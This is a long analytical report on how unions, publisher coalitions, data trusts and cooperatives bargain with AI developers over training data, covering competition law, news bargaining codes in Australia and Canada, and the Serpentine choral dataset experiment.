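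Game performers went on strike over AI that July and stayed out for 11 months. The resulting agreement requires consent and payment at every company that signed it, and the union's members did get to vote on it. Replica closed on 30 June 2025 after struggling to raise money and turn a profit, according to MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down* (2025). There is no sign that the union's terms caused the closure. The union's contract with Replica, a small company, had never bound its larger competitors.

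### How Le Monde's journalists got 25%

French journalists had a legal advantage that Hollywood writers lacked. The EU's 2019 copyright directive gave press publishers a right to be paid when online services reuse their articles. It also required countries to give the articles' authors an appropriate share of the income. France wrote this into law the same year and left the size of the share to collective agreements between publishers and journalists' representatives. If they cannot agree, either side can take the dispute to a commission.

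Lawmakers were thinking of Google and Facebook. At Le Monde, the unions negotiated a 25% share of this income for journalists, and the newspaper then applied the agreement to money from AI developers. If €4 million from a developer counted under such an agreement, journalists would get €1 million, or €2,000 each if 500 of them shared it equally. Money that the publisher books as advertising or technical support might not count.

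The law guarantees a share but no particular amount, and results vary. The news agency Agence France-Presse reportedly agreed to pay each journalist a flat €275 a year. A flat sum is predictable, but it does not grow when the publisher signs another deal.

American newsrooms have no equivalent law, and their unions have done better on working practices than on money. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that NewsGuild contracts protect union members' work and require human oversight of AI-assisted journalism. Politico's union took a grievance over AI-written summaries and reports to arbitration, and in late 2025 the arbitrator ruled that the company had broken the contract's rules on notice and human oversight. American unions that want a share of the money must first persuade the employer to pay one, whereas Le Monde's unions only had to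 negotiate its size.

### Works councils and data workers

In Germany and several other European countries, employees also elect works councils, which represent everyone in a workplace whether or not they belong to a union. A German employer needs its council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court rejected a council's attempt to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT. The employees used their own accounts in a web browser, so the company could not see what they did and the rule on monitoring did not apply. A works council can be powerful when a company installs its own AI system, but the council has no authority over the developer that trained the system.

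Data workers, who label material and rate answers for AI developers, come closer to influencing a model. But contractors usually employ them, so the developer can say it is not their employer. In early 2023, people who rated Google's search results for the contractor Appen received a raise from about $10 to about $14 an hour after a campaign by the Alphabet Workers Union. The union had no exclusive right to represent them and relied on petitions and publicity. The raise gave them no say over the guidelines they had to follow, which define what counts as a good result.

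### Who is left out

A right to refuse protects some union members more than others. A star can turn down a scan and still get the part. The actor Caroline Kwan told Aftermath that most performers lack that leverage and fear losing both the job and future work. Minimum rates help these performers more than consent rules do, because the rates apply even to those who felt unable to refuse.

Freelancers are usually outside the bargaining unit, and competition law can bar them from setting prices together. French law partly addresses this for journalists by presuming that those who write regularly for a newspaper are employees. Marciniak recommends extending protection to freelance, temporary, subcontracted and platform workers, who often fall outside conventional bargaining.

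Legislation can protect some people whom union contracts miss. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members*, a California law voids a clause that lets a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done, if the clause doesn't describe the use reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. The law gives non-union actors part of what SAG-AFTRA members won by striking, but it doesn't set minimum pay or provide anyone to file a grievance.

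Many people whose work trains AI, such as novelists, bloggers and people who answer questions on Reddit, did not produce that work for an employer. They have no employer to strike against or picket, and the AI developer has no legal duty to negotiate with them.

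## Bargaining groups for creators who are not employees

Novelists, illustrators and freelance journalists could try to copy the unions by forming a group, agreeing on a price for AI training and refusing to license their work for less. This is ordinary bargaining when employees do it, but it may be illegal price-fixing when self-employed people do, because competition law treats each of them as a separate business.

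### When agreeing on a price is illegal

Congress passed the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, in 1890. Twelve of the first thirteen successful lawsuits under it were against unions, according to the *Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity by Workers* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator. Congress responded in 1914 and 1932 with laws that created a labour exemption, which protects workers who organise or bargain over pay and conditions.

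The FTC argued in its January 2025 statement that the exemption can cover independent contractors, as long as the dispute is about pay for their labour or their working conditions. It relied on a 2022 appeals court ruling in favour of 37 jockeys in Puerto Rico, who had refused to race until they got better pay and safer conditions.

The same test excludes most creators who have something to license. In 1942, the Supreme Court refused to protect a group of self-employed fishermen because their dispute was about the price of fish. Three years later, in a Dramatists Guild case, an appeals court refused to apply the exemption to playwrights because they were bargaining over the sale of a finished product or rights in it. A novel that a developer wants for training is also a finished product. The exemption is a much better fit for people who rate a model's answers for an hourly fee. A union can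 also lose its protection by combining with businesses to restrain trade, so a writers' union would risk losing it by agreeing with publishers on a common price.

Contractors cannot rely on the FTC's view either. It does not bind private plaintiffs, so a developer could sue a group that the agency had chosen to leave alone. A critic writing for the Federalist Society argued that the FTC's statement contradicts about a hundred years of case law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against it. His one-page *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) objected to an outgoing administration announcing new policy and did not discuss the legal reasoning. The law firm Proskauer notes that Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman.

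EU competition law poses a similar problem. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Dutch union's minimum fees for self-employed substitute musicians in orchestras were subject to competition law unless the musicians were really employees in disguise. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2022, people who work alone and mainly sell their own labour may bargain together if their position resembles an employee's, for example because one client provides at least half of their income from work. The Commission also promised not to act against their collective agreements with any client that has ten or more staff or an annual turnover above €2 million, which would include every large AI developer.

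These guidelines cover working conditions, however, and exclude people who only earn money from an asset, such as a flat they rent out. Licensing a back catalogue looks more like renting out a flat than doing a job. Authors and performers are better placed than other sellers because the Commission also promised not to act against the collective agreements they make under the EU's 2019 copyright directive. These promises do not bind national courts.

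### Proposed safe harbours

In June 2026, Representative Deborah Ross and three colleagues introduced the *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would create a safe harbour (protection from liability for specified conduct) that lets musicians and songwriters who own their copyrights negotiate together with large streaming services and generative AI companies, or refuse together to license to them. To qualify, they must have earned less than $1 million in licensing revenue from those copyrights in the previous year or count as a small business.

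The bill's conditions could defeat its purpose. One of them allows only the music creators and a "Dominant Online Music Distribution Platform" to take part in the negotiations. Read literally, this excludes lawyers, managers and unions, so musicians would have to bargain for themselves. It also excludes any AI company that does not run a large streaming service, even though the bill expressly allows bargaining with AI companies. This is probably a drafting mistake, which could be fixed if the bill is reintroduced after it lapses at the end of the current Congress in January 2027.

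Australia already has a broader rule. Since 2021, businesses and contractors with a turnover below A$10 million have been able to bargain together after sending the competition regulator a short notice. The rule does not protect joint refusals to deal, for which a group needs separate approval.

| Rule | Who can use it | Licences for finished work | Joint refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US labour exemption | Workers bargaining over pay or conditions | Probably not covered | Protected |
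| EU guidelines | People who work alone and mainly sell their labour | Doubtful, except for some agreements by authors and performers | Judged case by case |
| Australian exemption | Businesses with a turnover below A$10 million | Covered | Not protected |
| US musicians' bill | Small owners of music copyrights | Covered for music | Protected |

In 1979, the US Supreme Court held that blanket licences from music collecting societies are not automatically illegal, partly because composers remained free to license their songs individually. That freedom makes a society easier to defend in court, but it weakens any joint refusal to license, including one by the Internet Licensing Collective, because members can still make their own deals.

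### From data as labour to appointed representatives

The idea of bargaining over data as workers bargain over wages predates today's chatbots. In a 2018 economics paper, Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and two colleagues argued that technology companies treat data as a by-product of people using free services, and that paying for it as labour would give people a reason to supply better data. In the *Harvard Business Review* that year, Lanier and Weyl proposed "mediators of individual data", organisations that would negotiate royalties or wages for their members and build a reputation for the quality of their data.

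Nicholas Vincent, Matthew Prewitt and Hanlin Li build on this work in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* and apply it to journalists, researchers and artists as well as ordinary users. They argue that competition pushes the price of information close to the cost of supplying one more copy, which is nearly zero. Producers could still earn a living because of obstacles such as copyright, secrecy and the difficulty of extracting useful insights from a large body of text. AI removes much of that difficulty, and copyright does not protect the facts and ideas it extracts.

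Once everybody can analyse the same public information, those with the most capital to act on it gain the most. A large company can turn a published discovery into a product, while the researcher who made the discovery cannot. In the extreme case, which the paper calls a "capital singularity", wealth and information end up with a few owners or even one. Producers respond by keeping more of their work secret or producing less. Even volunteers may stop contributing to free software or open science if they conclude they are mainly helping large companies.

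The proposed remedy is a trusted representative that holds a group's information and releases it only on agreed terms. It would negotiate the price, what developers may use the information for, and what they must report back. The final version, presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, focuses on small and medium-sized producers and says they need to be able to appoint such representatives. Vincent, Prewitt and Li doubt that regulation alone would work, because AI companies have political influence and governments struggle to coordinate. They also doubt that freely available models would solve the problem, since people still need capital to profit from them.

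Competition pushes prices towards zero only if rival sellers offer much the same thing, so the argument fits forum posts better than The Wall Street Journal. News Corp's deal with OpenAI shows that a large seller of fresh material can charge a great deal. A bargaining group raises prices by ending competition among its members, and Vincent, Prewitt and Li concede in a footnote that "labor cartel" conditions would also be unhealthy. A high common price would also strengthen Peukert's concern that only the largest AI companies can afford the best data. Vincent, Prewitt and Li mention one possible answer, a shared pool of data that everyone except the market leaders can use freely.

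### What a joint refusal is worth

Suppose a country has ten newspapers. Before paying any of them, a developer makes a profit of $100 million from answering news questions if it can use all ten, $98 million with nine, $85 million with one and $40 million with none.

A newspaper that bargains alone can ask for at most $2 million, because that is what the developer loses without it, so the ten bargaining separately would get no more than $20 million in total. If all ten refuse jointly, the developer stands to lose $60 million, and they can ask for up to that amount. However, the joint deal gives each newspaper at most $6 million, while one that leaves the group and becomes the only seller can ask for up to $45 million.

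Developers can take advantage of this. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive who now advises the publisher Mediahuis, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one licensing deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. The other publishers then have much less bargaining power when they withhold their work, though OpenAI may just be choosing the cheapest way to cover a country.

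Even a united group has less bargaining power when the developer can get material elsewhere. In the example, if scraped copies and foreign news agencies would still let the developer make $95 million, the ten newspapers together could ask for no more than $5 million. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that American courts have not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission, so a group can stay united and still find that the developer does not need its permission. Vincent, Prewitt and Li recognise this danger and urge producers to block access for developers that have not negotiated, but blocking does not affect copies that developers already have.

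Danish publishers have come closest to testing this. Since 2021, one organisation, DPCMO, has negotiated for almost the entire Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster. When the Reuters Institute reported on the group, no member had signed separately with OpenAI. DPCMO had interim agreements with search engines such as Google and Bing, though it was still arguing with Google over the price. It had no agreement with most of the large generative AI companies. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, said that OpenAI, and Google in the case of Gemini, did not dispute having trained on Danish articles but would not pay. Collective bargaining had not secured payment from OpenAI, and in February 2026 DPCMO announced a lawsuit against the company.

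### What would keep the representative loyal

Vincent, Prewitt and Li say much less about loyalty. They write that trusted representatives would care about their members' well-being and culture, and would not simply pursue wealth or power. They do not explain how to get such representatives, and they propose no elections, audits or way to dismiss one who does badly. Their suggested tools for estimating the value of data would help members judge a deal, but only if members could see its terms.

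Whoever controls a large pool of rights faces the temptation to favor developers or the group's biggest members. A developer could fund the group's technology or hire its staff, and the biggest members could threaten to leave unless they get better rates. Michels's argument about expertise also applies to these groups.

*Sectoral Data Bargaining*, from Prewitt's organisation RadicalxChange, adds a right for every individual to opt out of an intermediary. This protects members who disagree with a deal, but each departure also gives the developer another possible seller. A group could limit this by letting members leave only at fixed dates, such as when a licence expires, so that nobody could quit to take a better offer while the group was refusing a deal.

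RadicalxChange is testing the idea with choir recordings and with news. In the news pilot, RadicalxChange and the OpenMined Foundation are building a tool to control who may train AI systems on proprietary articles. News organisations or industry representatives would operate the tool, so a reporter would still depend on an employer to use it well.

### Laws that make platforms bargain

Australia and Canada have passed laws meant to give news publishers bargaining power with search engines and social networks. The laws were not aimed at AI developers, but their results show what happens when a government forces a technology company to negotiate over other people's content.

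Under Australia's 2021 news bargaining code, the Treasurer can designate a platform, which must then bargain with registered news businesses. The businesses may negotiate together. If talks over payment fail, each side names a figure and arbitrators normally have to choose one of the two, which discourages extreme demands. For example, if a publisher demands A$10 million, a platform offers A$2 million and the arbitrators think A$5 million is fair, they will probably pick the platform's figure because it is closer. If the publisher had asked for A$7 million, it would probably have won.

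By the end of 2025, no Treasurer had designated a platform. The threat of designation alone led Google and Facebook to sign more than 30 private deals. Before signing, Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week and won changes to the law. Rod Sims, who led the competition regulator when it designed the code, estimated the payments at more than A$200 million a year.

The contracts are secret, so outsiders cannot say exactly how the publishers divided that money. News Corp, Nine and Seven all signed deals. The best evidence that money reached journalism comes from the ABC, the public broadcaster, which used its payments to hire more than 50 journalists outside the big cities. But the code did not require publishers to spend the money on reporting or share it with their writers. Some smaller outlets gained by bargaining together. Country Press Australia, for example, negotiated for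 about 160 regional newspapers with the regulator's permission. But Facebook refused to make deals with the broadcaster SBS and with The Conversation, a site where academics write about the news.

In March 2024, Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. Nine cut about 200 jobs that June and cited the lost Meta income as one reason. The government could have designated Meta, but Meta could then have removed news from its services. In December 2024, the government therefore proposed a charge that large platforms would owe whether or not they carried news, but could reduce by paying publishers. It was still consulting on the design in late 2025.

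Meta had already shown in Canada that it was willing to stop carrying news. Canada's Online News Act, passed in 2023, also provides for compulsory bargaining and arbitration, but it applies only to platforms that make news available. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there in August 2023. A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets had lost about 85% of their engagement on those two services. Around 30% of local outlets had stopped posting on social media altogether.

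Google stayed and agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, in return for an exemption from bargaining with each publisher. The rules limit the public broadcaster to 7% of the money and private broadcasters to 30%, which leaves at least C$63 million for newspapers and online outlets. The Canadian Journalism Collective pays outlets according to the hours their journalists work, so a small local paper doesn't get less for having few readers. But the money goes to the employer, which does not have to raise anyone's pay. An outlet also generally needs at least two journalists to qualify.

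Google also chose who would distribute its money. It picked the collective, founded by smaller and independent outlets, over a rival proposal from larger publishers and broadcasters. A buyer that selects the sellers' representative could easily choose a weak one, but here the government had already fixed the limits for each type of outlet and Google had agreed to the total, so the collective had little left to concede. In August 2025, Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested he was open to rethinking the law, and Meta was still blocking news in Canada late that year.

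Meta could leave because its users would keep scrolling without news, but a search engine without news would be much less useful. AI developers would have less to lose than Google if a similar law covered only training, because their existing models have already learned from the articles. They would need articles more for answers about current events, but they could still take the facts from outlets outside the scheme. A charge like the one Australia proposed would remove the advantage of leaving, though the government would then influence the payments as much as negotiation did.

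### SPUR

Many publishers are trying to agree on common rules without bargaining collectively over price. In February 2026, the BBC, the Financial Times, The Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph announced a coalition called Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR). By October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, including The New York Times and The Economist, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026).

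SPUR's main product so far is a standard for reporting how AI systems use articles. At present, as the newsletter News Machines explains, a developer can measure which articles its systems fetch and why, while the publisher has to price a licence without that information. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*, describes the five events that the first full version records:

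- the system retrieves an article;
- the article enters the material from which the system writes an answer;
- the answer cites the article;
- the system presents the article's content to a user;
- the user engages with it, for example by clicking.

These distinctions affect what a publisher could charge for. *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that David Buttle, one of SPUR's leaders, wants payment to depend on how often a system uses an article, because a fee for each fetch doesn't cover reuse.

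The standard is voluntary, and no AI company had committed to it when SPUR released it in October. Publishers also had no way to check the figures that developers would report, a problem SPUR referred to its technical committee. The standard cannot make anyone buy a licence, and SPUR's technical lead, Alex Springer, said that companies can often get the same articles faster through scraping services that offer free credits. *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the groups appealed to EU and Canadian leaders in October, and that the campaign included backing for SPUR's standard.

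SPUR does not negotiate licences, and its members keep full control of their own deals. This reduces the risk of a price-fixing case, but it also means that members have not agreed to refuse anything together. Some members prefer this arrangement. Douglas McCabe, The Guardian's strategy chief, told a conference that collective licensing "frankly will minimise the outcome". Le Monde's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, asked what use SPUR would be to a newspaper that already has deals with several AI companies. Large publishers may well do better alone, but a small publisher that cannot get a deal gains only information from SPUR unless developers agree to pay.

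Individual writers have no clear way to join SPUR. SPUR's *Frequently asked questions* invites news organisations to become members and trade bodies to become affiliates. Founding members pay the highest fees and sit on the board. In June 2026, Tobitt listed 13 affiliates, all publishing or media industry bodies, with no journalists' union or authors' society among them. SPUR has also invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join an advisory board on AI licensing, meant to bring publishers and AI companies together.

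A union could still use SPUR's records to argue that writers should get a share of the income. But the reports go to the owner of the content, so staff writers, and freelancers who have sold their rights, would have to get them from the publisher.

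## Data trusts, data cooperatives and the laws that govern them

Data protection law gives people rights over their personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, such as a courier's routes or a patient's blood sugar readings. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), of which Britain has its own version, lets people get a copy of the data a company holds about them, move some of it to another company, object to certain uses and sometimes have it deleted. But people don't own most of this data the way newspapers and novelists own copyrights, which a group can refuse to license.

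These rights would carry more weight if a data intermediary, which manages or shares data on behalf of the people the data is about, exercised them for many people together.

### How a data trust would work

In English law, a trustee holds property for beneficiaries and must act only in their interest. In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed using this arrangement for data. Suppose 20,000 people with a rare disease hand their data rights to a trust. The trustees ask hospitals and app makers for copies of the members' data, pool them, and negotiate with a developer that wants to train a diagnostic model. They can set conditions, such as a ban on sales to insurers, or turn the developer down.

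The trustees would owe members "undivided loyalty", which courts can enforce. In English law, a trustee who secretly took a consulting fee from the developer would have to hand it over even if the members had lost nothing. American unions' duty of fair representation is much looser. Delacroix and Lawrence also wanted many trusts with different aims, so that people could choose among them and switch if disappointed. But a developer that needed only some of the patients could then sign with whichever trust asked for least, as it can with newspapers that bargain separately.

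The rights are also narrower than they sound. The GDPR's right to move data covers only data that a person supplied or generated by using a service, and it applies only where the company processes that data on the basis of consent or a contract. A trust could not use it to demand a profile that the company had inferred. Deleting a patient's records does little to change a model already trained on them. Lawyers also disagree about whether trustees can hold data rights as property. Delacroix and Lawrence allowed for public or private funding to pay the trustees, but trustees who depended on developers' money would have a reason to please them.

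### Whether a platform could owe the same loyalty

The law professor Jack Balkin proposed a version that needs no separate organisation. Companies such as Facebook and Google would become "information fiduciaries", owing their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty similar to those that doctors and lawyers owe their patients and clients.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen doubted that platforms could be loyal to users. The companies' directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and their business depends on watching users closely. Khan and Pozen also feared that treating platforms as fiduciaries would make people complacent about the platforms' power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation.

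*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, defends Balkin's idea and argues that Khan and Pozen greatly overstate the threat from corporate law. Directors may not break the law to raise profits, so a statute that created duties to users would limit what they could do for shareholders.

This answers the legal objection better than the practical one. A company that earns more by interpreting a vague duty loosely will probably do so, and its users cannot replace the directors. Balkin's duties would also protect only a platform's own users, not people whose posts an AI developer had scraped from someone else's website.

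### The 2019 pilots and Sidewalk Labs

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, ran three data trust pilots that ended in 2019. The pilots covered the illegal wildlife trade, food waste, and city services in the London borough of Greenwich. Most of the data came from organisations, so the pilots did not test whether individuals would hand their rights to a trustee.

The Open Data Institute also meant something different by the term. Its *Data trusts decision making report* describes a data trust as an intermediary between those who provide data, those who use it and others with a stake. The trust's main task is to help both providers and users share data with confidence, and a body that serves both sides cannot owe undivided loyalty to one of them. Pinsent Masons reported that, after the pilots, the institute's chief executive, Jeni Tennison, called for more research into "people-led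 data trusts" and said it was still necessary to learn how to monitor, audit and regulate trusts.

In 2017, Sidewalk Labs, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, won the right to plan a waterfront district full of sensors in Toronto. Residents worried about surveillance, and in 2018 the company proposed that an independent "civic data trust" approve the collection and use of data in the district, including by Sidewalk Labs itself. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner who advised the project, wanted everyone who collected data to remove identifying details from it immediately. She resigned that October after learning that the trust could not force other companies to do so.

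Sidewalk's 2019 plan renamed the body the Urban Data Trust, though Sidewalk admitted that it was not a trust in the legal sense. Its five-member board would have controlled "urban data", a category Sidewalk had invented, which left out data that people gave directly to apps and websites. Sidewalk would have had to apply to the board like everyone else, but it had already decided what the board could examine and by what rules. In October 2019, Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge of the land, insisted on leading data governance itself, and Sidewalk dropped the trust. Sidewalk abandoned the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty during the pandemic.

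The Urban Data Trust never operated, so we can't know whether its board would have resisted Sidewalk. Sidewalk wrote the rules from the start, so the design is closer to what Stigler described than to capture. A public agency with control over the land was able to reject the design, which residents could not have done alone.

*Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021), from the Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute, looked for a real data trust by surveying 45 people, 22 of whom were building or running such projects. It listed six functions of a trust, including pooling data, negotiating its use and binding trustees to act for members. Seven respondents claimed all six. When the researchers checked, they found that one had given no name, two were not yet active, two made technology for other people's trusts and one preferred not to call itself a trust.

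That left Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit that helps drivers and couriers get their data from the apps they work for. The researchers found no clear evidence that it had trustees with a duty of loyalty, and the organisation agreed that it did not meet the definition. Later writers have been less strict. The UK government lists it as a data trust, and *From policy to practice in data governance and responsible data stewardship* (Powar, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as working under the framework of one. People who join something called a data trust should therefore check whether a court could hold its managers to account.

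### Cooperatives and data unions

Members of a cooperative rely on votes, while beneficiaries of a trust rely on a court. The UK Government's *Empowering people through data intermediaries* (2026) distinguishes cooperatives, which pool data for members' benefit or a shared cause, from data unions, which sell pooled data and divide the revenue. Swash, for example, is a data union that records members' web browsing and sells the pooled data. Data unions are not trade unions, and their members do not necessarily elect anyone.

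Real organisations don't fit the categories neatly. Driver's Seat, founded in Colorado in 2019, was a cooperative of drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft. Drivers shared their records through an app that showed them how to earn more, but the cooperative also sold combined data to city transport agencies. The Aapti Institute and the ODI compared it in 2021 with MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative, and Open Humans, an American non-profit for people who donate data to research.

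| Organisation in 2021 | Who approved a use of data | What an individual controlled | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's Seat | A board with at least 51% workers | Withdrawing consent and requesting deletion | Data sales, with at least 51% of profits for members |
| MIDATA | An ethics board, then a majority of members | Consent to each project | Mostly grants and other private funding |
| Open Humans | An open review by members | Consent to each project | Grants |

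MIDATA gave members the most protection. A drug company had to satisfy the ethics board, win a vote in which each member had an equal vote, and then get consent from each person whose data it wanted to use. But members had to judge one proposal after another, and Michels would have expected most of them to leave those decisions to the experts on the board.

Driver's Seat asked less of its members and gave the board more power. Colorado law guaranteed workers a majority of the board and a share of the profits, but that share can be a small part of revenue even without any misconduct. If the cooperative sold data for $100,000 and spent $90,000 on staff and software, members would be sure of only $5,100 of the $10,000 profit, or about 5% of revenue.

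Most projects in the survey were small and depended on outside funding. Half had no more than 1,000 members, and only a quarter described any earned income, such as membership fees or data sales. An intermediary that depends on grants can be loyal to its members and still close when the grant ends. Powar and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022 and found only two projects with a strictly technical background, both of which had shut down by the time the survey was published.

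### Fifteen choirs and an AI dataset

The Choral Data Trust Experiment tested collective control on material that people recorded specifically to train AI. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst wrote a songbook and recorded 15 community choirs across the UK singing it. They worked with IRCAM, a French music research institute, and engineers from the AI company Stability AI to train models for *The Call*, an exhibition that opened in autumn 2024 at Serpentine, a public gallery in London.

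In March 2024, the plan was for Serpentine to act as data trustee, according to Jebb's *London's Serpentine Galleries calls for artists and institutions to become ‘stewards’* (2024). *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger et al., 2024) describes the body that resulted, a "Trusted Data Intermediary" made up of Serpentine curators, legal experts and an independent data steward. The steward, Jennifer Ding, dealt with the choirs and explained over video calls how the training worked. Ding also helped lead the experiment and is the paper's first author, so this account comes from the people who ran it.

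The team then surveyed the singers. The paper reports "over 100 responses from each of the 15 choirs", but the project had only hundreds of singers, so this probably means more than 100 in total, with every choir represented. Only 4% of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model on their singing for the exhibition, while more than 25% were uncomfortable with other people training one. Over 92% were interested in credit for their choir, but 34% wanted it for themselves. Some found it dehumanising to hear their singing called "data".

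These answers are a good reason not to ask a single yes-or-no question about AI training, because many of the same singers would have answered differently depending on who was asking. Ding and colleagues suggest that openness reduced the singers' unease about the exhibition model. That is plausible, but the singers had also met the artists and sung their music, and the survey cannot separate the two effects.

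The team drafted the licence terms from a poll on Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and groups those who vote alike. The poll began with 20 statements about who might use the recordings and for what. Voters fell into three groups. Two were wary of public sharing and of anyone making a profit, and the third was more permissive. About 90% of voters agreed to share the dataset with users who kept to the licence. Around 80% were interested in non-commercial sharing, as long as users credited the choirs and released their own work on the same terms.

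Although the poll collected over 700 votes, only 37 people took part. If four of them had changed their minds about a statement, its result would have moved by about 11 percentage points. Those who voted may also have cared more about AI than the rest of their choirs.

Lawyers turned the preferences into three legal arrangements:

- Serpentine became the legal entity that signs contracts, licenses the dataset and enforces the terms.
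- A Performance Rights Agreement between Serpentine and the singers covers permitted uses and users, security, credit and payment.
- A Data Rights Mandate lets soloists, whose voices are identifiable, authorise the intermediary to use their data protection rights for them.

Relying on performers' rights avoids much of the doubt about whether a trustee can hold data rights, because British law treats several performers' rights as property that a singer can transfer.

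In January 2025, Serpentine (2025) issued a licence that largely follows the poll. It allows people to train models for non-commercial art, education, research or private use, provided they share any model they publish on similar terms. They may not extract the soloists' recordings. Anyone with another purpose, including a commercial one, must write to Serpentine for permission. The licence does not require Serpentine to ask the choirs before granting it, although its agreement with the singers limits what it can allow.

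The licence has other weak points. Users must delete the recordings when it ends, but the clause does not mention models trained on them. They must also follow a code of conduct, but the published licence has a blank placeholder where the code's web address should be. The licence also does not restrict anything people could lawfully do without permission, so it would not stop a developer from training on the recordings in a country where the law allows it.

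The singers had real influence on the terms but were not beneficiaries of a trust. According to BCS's *The Call at the Serpentine*, the aim was to share power equally between those who create data and those who use it, which is incompatible with a trustee's undivided loyalty to the singers. Dryhurst said the team was still deciding whether a trust was the best framework, and Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) puts the word "trust" in quotation marks. Serpentine also had roles that could conflict, since it commissioned the exhibition, represented the singers and now decides who else may use their voices. There is no sign that it has abused this position, but the singers have no obvious way to replace it.

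Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training*, the gallery's own project page, lists participatory decision-making and legal constraints as particular challenges. Ding and colleagues ask how to keep people informed, earn their trust and take account of their differences in a much larger dataset. If one steward can look after 500 singers, a dataset with 10 million contributors would need 20,000 stewards. The artists also could not make the dataset without the choirs, which gave the choirs an advantage that forum users lack.

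### Europe's neutrality rules

The EU tried to create trustworthy intermediaries through its 2022 Data Governance Act. An organisation must notify a national regulator before it offers data intermediation services. It can also ask the regulator to confirm that it follows the rules, and may then display an official logo. The Act excludes services that focus on copyright material, so it does not cover the typical collecting society.

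The main rules require providers to be neutral. A provider must run the service through a separate legal entity, cannot use the data for its own purposes, and cannot offer better terms to customers who buy its other products. Without such rules, a large platform could invite people to pool their data and then use it to improve its advertising. Neutrality alone would not make a provider bargain hard for anyone, but the Act also requires a service that helps individuals use their data rights to act in those individuals' best interests.

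Few organisations have taken up the scheme. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to repeal the Act and move a lighter version of it into another law. Registration would become voluntary, and a company could keep its intermediary in-house as long as it kept the intermediary's work separate from its other business. The main argument for the change, as the UK Government summarises it, is that providers would save the cost of registering and of running a separate company, and new ones could enter more easily.

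EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, opposes the change. Its paper *Improvements needed on the Data Acquis-related parts of the Digital Omnibus* argues that the Commission never established why so few organisations used the existing scheme. It warns that people may trust an official label after the duties behind it have weakened. It also points out that regulators can more easily check whether two companies are legally separate than whether two departments of one company are kept apart. EDRi wants registration to remain compulsory, with a strict ban on providers using the data for themselves.

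EDRi is right that it matters what keeps good intermediaries out. If the obstacle is paperwork, voluntary registration should help. If the obstacle is that companies won't hand over data or that people see little benefit in joining, voluntary registration will attract few serious providers, and the members of those it does attract will have less protection. In June 2026, the UK government still described the change as a proposal that might not take effect.

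### When data holders refuse the representative

A more basic problem for British intermediaries is that companies often refuse to deal with them. The UK's data protection law expressly lets people authorise somebody else to complain or claim compensation for them, but it has no such wording for the rights to get a copy of data, move it or delete it. According to the UK Government's consultation, published on 8 June 2026, companies cite this gap when they reject intermediaries' requests. They also delay requests, and some have good reason to be careful, since a fraudster could pose as an intermediary.

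The law does not clearly forbid such requests. The EU's rules for intermediaries assume that third parties can use the same rights, and California expressly lets consumers appoint agents. The British government is considering several remedies. It could amend the law to say that people can delegate these rights, or it could authorise intermediaries and require companies to accept their requests. It could also make the largest technology firms provide automatic data transfers, or rely on codes of practice and guidance.

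Amending the law would remove companies' best excuse for refusing requests from intermediaries, but a company that wanted to keep its data could still ask for one proof of identity after another. Guidance seems even less promising, because the government admits that the data protection regulator's earlier guidance did not change companies' behaviour as intended. Requiring companies to accept requests from authorised intermediaries would address the refusals most directly, but the government thinks a full authorisation scheme may go further than the evidence justifies and could keep new providers out.

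Worker Info Exchange shows how much effort it can take to overcome a refusal. It gathers drivers' requests for their data and pools the results so that drivers can challenge their pay and dismissals. Its founders were among the drivers who beat Uber in the UK Supreme Court in 2021 over their employment status. In 2023, drivers it supported won a ruling from an Amsterdam appeal court that Uber and the taxi app Ola had to disclose more about automated decisions. Drivers whose livelihood depends on an app have a strong reason to pursue such a case, but most people have much less at stake. Britain's competition regulator estimated that if 50,000 to 100,000 more people used compulsory transfers of Google search data, users would gain about £1 million a year, which is only £10 to £20 for each additional user.

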